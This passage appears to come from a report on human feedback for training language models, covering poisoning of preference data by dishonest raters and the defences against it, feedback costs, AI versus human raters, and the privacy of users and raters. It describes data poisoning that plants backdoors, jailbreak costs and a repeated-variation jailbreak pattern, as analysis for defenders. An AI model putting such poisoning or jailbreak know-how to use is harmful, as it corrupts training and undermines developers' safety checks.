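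Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of the data, while Rando and Tramèr conclude the opposite. If a service trains on a million votes, an attacker who needs 5% of them must poison 50,000, while one who needs a fixed number might have to poison only a few hundred. The experiments don't settle which is right, because Rando and Tramèr repeated the same data instead of enlarging the dataset, and Hillel and colleagues used at most 10,000 ordinary votes.

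Users can also poison feedback without meaning to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which someone jailbroke a model and then praised the answer. Training on such praise would reward the jailbreak.

### Asking several people

The simplest defence is to have several people rate each comparison and go with the majority. If 5% of raters are dishonest and the developer assigns three at random to each comparison, the dishonest ones will form a majority only 0.7% of the time.

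A single attacker can still do some damage under a majority vote, because honest raters disagree. If each honest rater picks the safer answer 75% of the time, a majority of three will pick it 84% of the time. Replacing one of them with an attacker who always picks the harmful answer lowers that figure to 56%. The developer also has to pay for three ratings instead of one, and a majority vote hides genuine differences of opinion. A cheaper precaution is to have one person write the prompt and another rate the answers.

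Neither approach works well for votes from users. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that a platform can't choose what its users ask or require them to rate the same thing again. Hiring people to check the votes would mean showing them users' conversations.

### Judging ratings and raters

Another defence is to look for suspicious ratings. A developer can train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining ratings, and discard those that disagree with the prediction. The developer can also count each person's suspicious ratings and discard everything from the people with the most.

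*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared these approaches on a model that learned to tell safe text from unsafe text. Half of the simulated users were "trolls". In one test, the trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In another, they submitted only unsafe text that was hard to recognise as unsafe, and always labelled it safe. The table shows the trained model's error rate.

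| Defence | Trolls who usually mislabel | Trolls who call hard unsafe text safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious ratings | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 12% | 28% |
| Discard exactly the bad ratings (ideal) | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two checks worked best against the first group. Meta planned to judge feedback to its public chatbot by user too, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). But every defence that discarded data made the results worse against the second group, which behaves more like Rando and Tramèr's attacker. The check on individual ratings caught only 12% of that group's bad labels, and 71% of what it discarded was correctly labelled. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had no correctly labelled examples of such text to learn from.

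Poisoned ratings are rare, so a check with a low false alarm rate can still discard more good ratings than bad ones. If 0.5% of ratings are bad, a check that catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will discard about ten good ratings for each bad one. The discarded good ratings may be especially valuable, since a rating that contradicts the model's prediction is sometimes a correction. In Revel and colleagues' experiment, discarding every disagreement would have removed about a quarter of the data.

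Cai and Li instead show each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and track how often the user prefers the better one. If attentive users prefer it 74% of the time, they will pick it about 37 times in 50, while someone who clicks at random will pick it about 25 times. In a simulation with 400 users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 60% to 64%.

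Reputation systems are useful against carelessness, but an attacker can earn a good reputation by voting honestly most of the time. Someone who reversed their choice on five of the 50 comparisons would still pick the better model about 35 times. These systems can also penalise honest people with unusual views. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which estimates each rater's tendency to make particular mistakes, assumes that every comparison has a true preference, but a contested question may not have one.

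### Limiting one person's influence

A developer can instead limit how much any one person can change the result, without deciding who is honest. Suppose five raters' answers imply that they value some quality at 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. If a rater who values it at 3 pretends to value it at 100, the average rises from 3 to 22.4, but the median stays at 3.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) propose a median rule of this sort. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the outcome of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also prove that if a method gives complete protection, so that none of k raters can ever benefit from lying, the trained model achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, under which a manipulation-proof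 rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

The median rule gives up complete protection for a better result, but it needs a lot of data from each rater. One term in its error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels, even when the minority is sincere.

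The simplest way to limit one person's influence is to cap the number of ratings each account can contribute. With a cap of five, an attacker who wants to submit 100 poisoned ratings needs 20 accounts, so the cap works only if the provider can stop people from opening extra accounts. Differential privacy also limits one person's influence, but it has its own drawbacks.

### Tracing raters and protecting them

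Many of these defences depend on knowing which ratings came from the same person. *RE-PO* (2025) used the rater identifiers in its dataset to give each of 227 human raters a separate reliability weight, which raised one model's win rate on a standard test from 39.3% to 44.4%.

A company can link one person's ratings using a random ID number, but a banned attacker can come back under a new number. To prevent that, the company has to check something harder to replace, such as an identity document or a bank account. It may also need to keep the records for a long time, because if someone discovers a backdoor a year after training, the company will want to find everything else the attacker submitted.

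But the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, and people can sometimes demand deletion sooner. The law still applies if a company replaces names with random numbers but can link the records back to people.

Raters have good reason to want that protection. In 2026, a breach exposed data about contractors at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the data included biometrics and screenshots, and that at least seven class actions followed. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, cites a complaint alleging that the stolen files included government identity documents and recordings of interviews. A company might keep records like these to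 verify who its raters are.

Not all monitoring of raters helps to catch dishonest ones. *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb brought complaints against Scale AI in October 2026 over how its Outlier platform tracks 900,000 workers. The five complaints concern tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). A company could remove advertising trackers without making dishonest raters harder to catch.

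A company could also label each rater's work with a random number, store the names separately, and delete the names after a fixed period. After the deletion, it could still discard all of a bad rater's work, but it could no longer identify the person or recognise them if they applied again.

Insiders can also use detailed records to steer a model, even when every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) simulated an organiser who uses people's past ratings to predict their future ones and decides who rates which items. In one experiment, 104 people each judged the safety of three chatbot answers. By choosing who judged which answers, the organiser raised the share of new answers that the trained model classified as unsafe from 16% to 72%. With a different split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5%.

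Each person still rated three answers and each answer still had three raters, with the same mix of genders, so checking those totals would have revealed nothing wrong. An auditor would need a record of who rated what, but the organiser relied on the same kind of record. In a similar experiment with ratings of road hazards, the steering stopped working when Liu and colleagues gave the organiser the wrong people's histories. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignored past ratings, also reduced the steering, but it left less freedom to match people to the tasks they know best.

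## What human feedback costs

Human feedback is expensive because a developer has to pay people to write prompts, compare answers and check the results. Technical subjects need experts, who charge more. Refusal training also needs red-teamers, and each new version of a model may need fresh comparisons. Many defences against dishonest raters add to these costs.

### Working out the bill

For any batch of ratings, roughly

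cost = items × ratings per item × minutes per rating × (hourly pay / 60) + overhead

For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid 26 crowdworkers $18 an hour to compare 500 pairs of answers and score 1,000 single answers. Four people judged each item, and the resulting 6,000 judgements cost $1,000 in total. If all of that went on wages, it paid for about 56 hours of work, or about 33 seconds per judgement.

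A person may need only half a minute to say which of two short answers reads better, but checking a legal argument takes longer. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to train models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts at the data supplier Mercor earn more than $85 an hour on average, according to the research firm Sacra. The table uses the formula to calculate the cost of 10,000 items before overhead. The times for the specialist and the lawyer are invented.

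| Rater | Hourly pay | Time per rating | One rating per item | Three ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $18 | 33 seconds | $1,700 | $5,000 |
| Specialist | $85 | 10 minutes | $142,000 | $425,000 |
| Lawyer | $400 | 15 minutes | $1 million | $3 million |

Overhead includes recruitment, training, quality checks and the supplier's share. Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, so its customers pay about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns. With that markup, the lawyers' three ratings per item would cost $4.5 million.

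Writing prompts can take longer than judging the answers. Anthropic's early crowdworkers did both, so their time per comparison included the writing. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from its customers, which saved that time.

Asking for rankings also saves time. InstructGPT's contractors could produce 36 pairs by ranking nine answers, instead of reading 72 answers to compare 36 separate pairs. But the pairs from a ranking overlap, so they contain less information than separate ones. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training data too closely and did worse on new examples.

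A developer can also learn more from each rating by choosing carefully which answers to compare. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the gap between two rewards is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 when one answer wins 99% of the time, so the even match is about 25 times as informative. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested several ways of choosing pairs and found that random pairing wasted ratings. With few ratings available, their best method combined an estimate of information gain with a Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar records.

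Comparisons for refusal training are especially inefficient. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model, reports that the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the safety comparisons. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. If each comparison cost $1, each pair with one safe and one unsafe answer would cost about $5.60. The other pairs are still useful, since one unsafe answer can be worse than another, but a pair of unsafe answers contains no example of a good refusal.

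### Dataset sizes, and why collection never quite ends

Published datasets grew quickly. InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic's first helpful-and-harmless dataset had about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of that data. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2.

Meta didn't publish what it paid for Llama 2's human preference data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the 2026 price of such data at $1 or more per item, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. At $1 to $10 per comparison, a dataset as large as Llama 2's would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million. This is a rough estimate, because it applies recent prices to older work.

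Developers collect so many comparisons partly because old ones go out of date. As training changes the language model's answers, the reward model becomes less accurate on them. Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones from the latest version of the model before each round of training. For similar reasons, Anthropic retrained its models about once a week for five weeks.

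The textbook describes a small contract with a data supplier as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers often throw away much of the early data while they and the supplier sort out the instructions. If half of the comparisons were unusable, the price of each useful one would double. A team also has to be ready to train on each batch as it arrives. According to the textbook, developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

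### What suppliers earn and laboratories spend

AI companies rarely disclose how much they spend on human feedback, but their suppliers' revenue gives some idea. Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and its rival Scale AI took in $870 million, Reuters reported (Vinn and Hu, 2025).

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as retold by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Foundation model developers therefore paid this one supplier about $560 million in six months. Mercor also sells evaluations and other training data, so only part of that was for RLHF, but the total is probably far more than the early preference datasets cost.

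The same figures give a rough estimate of the labour involved. Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, which at $85 an hour would pay for 4.8 million hours of work, or about 4,600 people working full time. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, including cooks, osteopaths, lawyers and doctors, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). If the work were spread evenly, each would have about six hours a week. A high hourly rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high income, and few people are likely to earn the $1,000 an hour in that headline.

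In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's revenue so far is consistent with the claim.

### The people at the cheaper end

Other workers have been paid much less for more disturbing tasks. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of text passages to an outsourcing firm in Kenya, starting in November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. The workers who labelled them took home less than $2 an hour, while a lawyer on $400 an hour earns at least 200 times as much.

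The Kenyan workers did their labelling for a tool that detects toxic text, not for RLHF, but refusal training exposes people to similar material. Anthropic's red-teamers had to read the harmful replies they provoked. In 53% of Meta's safety comparisons, someone had to read at least one unsafe answer.

In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California, alleging that disturbing material they handled for AI training had harmed them psychologically. Higher pay doesn't remove this risk. A developer can reduce it by limiting how long each person spends on such work, but must then recruit and train more people to make the same number of comparisons.

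### Letting a model do the rating

AI feedback can reduce the expense and the exposure. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* describes a two-stage method that starts from a "constitution", a short list of written principles.

In the first stage, a model answers harmful prompts, criticises its answers using a principle, and rewrites them. The developers then train it to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, then apply reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

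This still relied partly on people. Anthropic's researchers wrote the principles and trained the reward model partly on human comparisons of helpfulness. They didn't directly compare human feedback with AI feedback.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google asked a large model which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". Models can favour an answer because of where it appears, so the researchers asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

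They estimated that each AI comparison cost $0.06. A comparison took two queries, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, at GPT-4's prices of $0.03 and $0.06 per thousand tokens. They estimated that a human comparison cost $0.67, based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. Neither figure includes setting up the process, and the human one also leaves out training the raters and any extra pay for experts.

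Other estimates suggest a larger gap. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending $720 on 2,000 human comparisons and $100 on about 50,000 by ChatGPT, or 36 cents and 0.2 cents each. *HRLAIF* (2024) puts the cost of labelling nine answers to a prompt at about ¥150 with human raters and ¥0.35 with AI. The textbook prices an AI comparison in 2026 at under one cent.

### Where AI ratings match human ones

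Lee and colleagues trained models on each kind of feedback and had people judge the results. Their baseline was a model without preference training.

| Test | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tests were not statistically significant, but AI feedback was clearly better for harmlessness. This doesn't show that AI feedback makes models harder to jailbreak, because the researchers used held-out prompts from an existing dataset rather than new attacks aimed at each model. A model that refused everything would have scored close to 100% on harmlessness.

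Oddly, the reward model trained on AI feedback was worse than the one trained on human feedback at predicting which reply people would consider less harmful (69.7% against 72.1%). Agreement with human choices may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training.

When judging ordinary helpfulness, even an old model could agree with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, ChatGPT matched the reference human choice 72% of the time, compared with 70.1% for other people. On summaries, ChatGPT matched it 63% of the time, compared with 69% for other people.

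AI raters are less reliable when they have to work out whether an answer is correct. In *HRLAIF*, a simple AI rater labelled only 55.55% of maths comparisons correctly, and splitting the task into several stages raised this to 80%. Larger raters also tend to be more reliable. The largest rater that Lee and colleagues tested on summaries agreed with people 78.0% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%.

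Asking the same model again is also less useful than asking another person. Different people make partly different mistakes, so a majority vote cancels some of them out, whereas one model may make the same mistake every time. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled judgements from the same model, its agreement with human judgements fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. The randomness may have caused some of the decline.

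Lee and colleagues warn that training can pass on an AI rater's biases and even amplify them. They recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Blind spots are a particular concern in refusal training, because an AI rater that doesn't recognise a disguised request as harmful may score the complying answer higher, and the new model could learn the same weakness. Human raters have faults too, though, such as a liking for flattery and long answers.

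AI feedback is also easier to keep up to date as the model changes. In one version of the Google experiment, the AI rater scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no separate reward model to go out of date. Each score was an average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the rater gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a similar system that used a reward model.

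### How much work is left for people

AI has taken over much more of the work of writing example answers than of comparing answers. According to the textbook, models now write better example answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence on preference data is mixed. Academic studies find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Their mix of human and AI data is not public.

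People also still write difficult prompts and establish the correct answers that tests depend on. This may explain why suppliers of human feedback are growing so fast even though an AI comparison costs less than a hundredth as much as a human one. Developers can use AI for easy comparisons and spend the savings on problems that only experts can judge. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace part of this work too. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that builds them.

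### What more spending buys

Paying for more ratings per comparison can reduce the effect of disagreement between raters. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 72.6% when a is about 84%. A majority of three raters would then be right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%, so each extra pair of ratings adds less than the one before. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons.

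This calculation is too optimistic when people disagree about what a good answer is. More votes then measure the majority's opinion more precisely, but they don't make that opinion right. For example, raters may disagree about how to answer a request for frank information about drugs, no matter how many raters a developer hires.

Disagreement is greatest when two answers are similar. Meta's safety reward model picked the preferred answer in 94.3% of safety comparisons where the rater had rated it significantly better, but in only 55.3% of those where the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure. Careless ratings are hardest to notice when the answers are evenly matched, though in theory these comparisons may be the most informative.

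More comparisons improve reward models, but with diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. If each doubling added one percentage point, five more points would take 32 times as much data, and a $500,000 dataset would become a $16 million one. This is consistent with Meta's finding that accuracy was still improving as its dataset passed a million comparisons, because a logarithm never levels off. Adding noise to protect raters' privacy would require more data.

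A more accurate reward model may not be much harder to attack, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. In a hypothetical case, a harmful request has 1,000 equally common disguises. Red-teamers try them at random, and training permanently fixes each one they find. After 2,300 tests, about 10% of the disguises still work, and an attacker who also picks at random needs about ten tries. After 4,600 tests, about 1% still work and the attacker needs about 100 tries. If each test costs the developer $10 and each try costs the attacker two cents, the developer has by then spent $46,000 on testing, and an attack costs about $2.

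The developer's position is better than that comparison suggests, because the same $46,000 protects against every attacker, and another $23,000 would make the attack ten times as expensive again. But real disguises aren't equally common, so red-teamers will keep rediscovering the popular ones and miss rare ones, and an attacker who finds a rare one can share it. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from $58 to over $14,000, far less than laboratories pay their data suppliers.

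Nobody seems to have published data on how attack success changes as a laboratory spends more on human comparisons. There is some evidence that the training method can matter more than the amount of feedback. In Han and colleagues' tests, for example, consistency training greatly improved robustness without any new human comparisons. Human testers would still have to look for attacks unlike those in the training data.

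## Who sees the conversations and what becomes of them

Developers can get feedback more cheaply by asking users to rate answers, but users' conversations are often private. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister Ana has stopped taking her medication for bipolar disorder, and asks what withdrawal symptoms to expect. The chatbot refuses, and he clicks thumbs-down. The conversation is useful for safety training because it may show over-refusal. It also contains Ana's medical history, and a stranger may have to read it to judge whether the refusal was right.

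### From the click to the trained model

Rating a response usually sends the company more than the rating. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic's staff can't open users' conversations by default, but Anthropic lists feedback as one of the exceptions. Even if a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves chats, a rating sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploaded files, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

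The company then stores the conversation on its servers. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to open users' chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters and improve its models. It logs each access.

Before anyone reviews a chat for training, Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. These steps hide the man's email address but not Ana's name, which is in the text he typed. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes a further step, in which automated tools filter or obscure sensitive data. The company doesn't say how often these tools miss something.

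Even a conversation with no names can identify someone. Google keeps related data, such as location, with the chats its reviewers have read, though it records location only as a general area with at least 1,000 users. Suppose a man in an area with 1,000 users mentions his occupation and his sibling's bipolar disorder in a chat. If one in 50 people there shares his occupation, one in 40 has a sibling with bipolar disorder, and these facts are independent, there is about a 60% chance that no other user in the area matches both.

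A conversation may leave the company when it is reviewed. OpenAI sends "select portions" of users' content to contractors for annotation. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for other firms, judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. At Anthropic, only a small number of people involved in model training have access.

If the developer turns the reviewer's judgment into a comparison, the conversation becomes training data for the reward model. The reward model outputs only a score, so using it doesn't show anyone the conversation, though staff who handle the training data may still be able to read it. The final language model is available to every user, so anything it has memorised could reach any of them. Deleting the original chat at this point doesn't change the model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that a user's data stays in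 models that have finished training and in training runs already under way.

### The user, the sister and the rater

Unlike the man, Ana didn't decide to type the question, and she may never learn that the conversation exists. Changing her own settings can't protect her, because the chat belongs to his account. The same problem arises when someone pastes a friend's message into a chatbot. Meta doesn't train its models on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, as Clark (2023) explains in a passage of *Privacy Matters* that the company clarified in November 2025.

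The rater's privacy is at risk in a different way, because judgments can reveal beliefs. Suppose a rater compares answers about a contested political issue. People on one side prefer the first kind of answer 70% of the time, and people on the other side prefer it 30% of the time. Each choice of that kind multiplies the odds that the rater is on the first side by 7/3, and each opposite choice divides them by the same amount. If the odds start even and the rater picks the first kind seven times out of ten, they end at

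(7/3)⁷ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

or about 97%. The rater never stated a political opinion. Ten comparisons were enough, and a regular contractor may make thousands. Removing the rater's name helps, but the developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person to catch dishonest raters, and that same link makes the inference possible.

### What the companies' terms allow

Until 2025, Anthropic was unusual in not training on consumer chats by default. Its *Who can view my conversations?* listed exceptions only for feedback, explicit requests and chats flagged for safety review. In August 2025 the company announced that it would ask every consumer to choose whether to allow training. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide, after which they couldn't continue without choosing. The company extended retention from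 30 days to five years for people who allow training.

Anthropic presents this change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for someone who clicks through without reading. The five-year retention period wasn't necessarily an extension for feedback, because an earlier policy let Anthropic keep feedback for ten years.

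OpenAI's rules are in *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and Meta's are mostly in its *Privacy Policy*, which took effect in December 2025. The table compares the terms for personal accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate rules for business customers, and OpenAI doesn't train on those customers' chats by default.

| Company | Trains on chats by default? | What a feedback click does | How long it keeps chats | How to opt out |
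|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Anthropic | Unless the user turns it off | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Turn off model improvement, or use incognito chats |
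| Google | Yes | Sends the last 24 hours of chats if saving is off | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person has reviewed them | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use temporary chats |
| Meta | Yes | Meta may train on chats with or without a rating | No fixed period | Submit an objection form where the law gives that right |

Someone who has opted out of training can easily opt a conversation back in by rating it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains this, but a thumbs-down button looks like a way to complain about one answer. It would be clearer to ask separately for permission to use the conversation.

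Opting out of training doesn't prevent all human review. Google keeps chats for 72 hours even when saving is off, and people may help review them for safety. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat as a violation, the company can keep it for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven.

### Exposures at contractors and suppliers

In August 2025, four contractors who had reviewed chats with Meta's AI through Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier platform described the chats to Business Insider. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, the chats repeatedly contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and two of the contractors had seen selfies. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) adds that some users sent explicit photos. The contractors considered unredacted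 personal data more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies.

Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle what they encounter. But it also said that contractors on personalisation projects are allowed to see some personal information. At least some of the access was therefore part of the job, so this wasn't a breach in the usual sense.

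Two months earlier, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link, including material about work for Meta, Google and xAI. Some listed workers' names and private email addresses, and one sorted workers into those who did good work and those suspected of cheating. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. A list of suspected cheaters can help a company remove poisoned feedback, but making it public can damage the reputation of someone who did nothing wrong.

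Attackers breached Mercor in 2026 through a poisoned update to LiteLLM, an open-source tool, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Besides the contractors' biometrics and screenshots, they may have obtained AI companies' training methods. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that one of the resulting class actions covers more than 40,000 people.

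Meta paused its work with Mercor. Benzinga reported that OpenAI kept working with the company while it investigated, and said the breach did not affect its users' data. If OpenAI is right, the breach mainly exposed the people supplying the feedback rather than those chatting with the models.

The plaintiffs in one lawsuit also allege that, before the breach, Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

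### What European law requires

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, and on consent to train on voice recordings. To improve its models with ordinary chats, it relies on "legitimate interests". This basis applies only if the company has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. People can also object to this use.

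The man's consent can't cover his sister, so a developer would probably need to rely on legitimate interests to use her data. To use her diagnosis, it would also need a further justification, such as explicit consent, because the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, politics, religion and sex life. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall into this category even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, so a file of ratings that reveals a rater's politics might qualify.

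Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. To judge a refusal, a reviewer may need the whole conversation, since an earlier message can change what the last one means. The need for everything else the user wrote that day is less clear, though Google says this context can help it understand the feedback.

The right to demand deletion can be hard to use. Google won't delete a reviewed chat when the user deletes their activity, because the chat is no longer connected to an account. The GDPR relaxes the duty to erase when a company can show that it can't tell whose data it holds. Unlinking a conversation from an account therefore protects the user from a curious reviewer, but it can prevent them from having the conversation deleted later.

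The law applies to the trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training data about a person, or obtain it through prompts, by any means people are reasonably likely to use. Those means can include jailbreaks, so a developer can't rely only on the model's refusal to reveal such data.

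Under the opinion, legitimate interests can justify training, depending on circumstances such as what people would reasonably expect. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, order it to delete data or, in some cases, order it to delete the model. The opinion doesn't analyse the special rules for sensitive data, so it doesn't resolve the hardest part of Ana's case.

Later decisions have been fairly favourable to developers. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, accepting at a preliminary stage that Meta had a legitimate interest. Private chats are a harder case, because people don't expect strangers to read them. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data without names isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. That could help an outside reviewer if the chat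 has been properly cleaned, but not if it still contains Ana's full name.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that legitimate interests can justify developing AI. The proposal included an unconditional right to object, but that right is of little use to people like Ana, who don't know that a developer has their data.

### Why real conversations are hard to replace

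Conversations with real users help developers find both harmful answers and over-refusals, because users disguise harmful requests in ways the developer hasn't thought of and ask innocent questions that look dangerous. Those innocent questions are often about drugs, illness, sex or violence, so the conversations most useful for reducing over-refusal are also some of the most private.

Some attacks are visible only in stored data. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a request until one works, and a filter that checks each prompt separately can miss the pattern. To detect such misuse, Anthropic has since June 2026 kept all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even those from business customers it had previously promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a tamper-proof log of any human access.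 Any other defence that has to compare requests over time involves the same loss of privacy.

The companies also override users' choices where the data is most useful for safety. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has turned training off. Anthropic may train its safety models on flagged conversations regardless of the user's setting. There is a good reason for this, since attackers would surely opt out if they could. But safety systems also flag harmless conversations by mistake, and the users in those conversations can't opt out either.

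Using synthetic data avoids exposing real people. A developer could have a model write thousands of questions about relatives who stop taking medication, with invented names and illnesses, and pair them with harmful requests. Meta uses synthetic data when it has too few real examples, and also to help make its models safe. Synthetic data should work well once the developer knows what kind of mistake to correct.

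Synthetic examples work less well for finding mistakes nobody has noticed, because a model that doesn't detect a particular way of disguising a request is unlikely to produce it. They can also leak private details if the model that writes them has memorised real chats or the developer gives it real chats to imitate.

Developers could instead train only on conversations from people who agree to it, such as paid testers. But paid testers may not behave like other users, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's red-teaming experiment missed at least one type of attack that worked. Ordinary users who consent are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 2% of chats are about a stigmatised illness, and 20% of the people in those chats agree to training, compared with 60% of everyone else. Only 0.7% of the training data would then be about the illness, and the model might go on refusing harmless questions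 about it.

A developer can combine these approaches by using a few real conversations to find a mistake and then writing synthetic examples to correct it. In Ana's case, the examples could keep the structure of the question but change the illness, the relationship and every identifying detail. The developer could then delete the original, though a person or a model would still have to read it first. Rewriting an unusual attack could also remove the wording that made it work, so the developer would have to test the new version against the model before deleting the original.

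## What a trained model leaks, and the price of differential privacy

Deleting a conversation after training doesn't change the model, which may still reveal something about the conversation. A model can memorise text from its training data and reproduce it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in that data, and it can work even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if a company trained a safety model only on conversations it had flagged as dangerous, confirming that someone's conversation was in the data would show that the company had flagged it.

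Preference training raises two separate privacy concerns. The trained model might leak the prompts and comparisons used in that training, and the training might hide text that the model memorised earlier without removing it.

### Leaks from preference training

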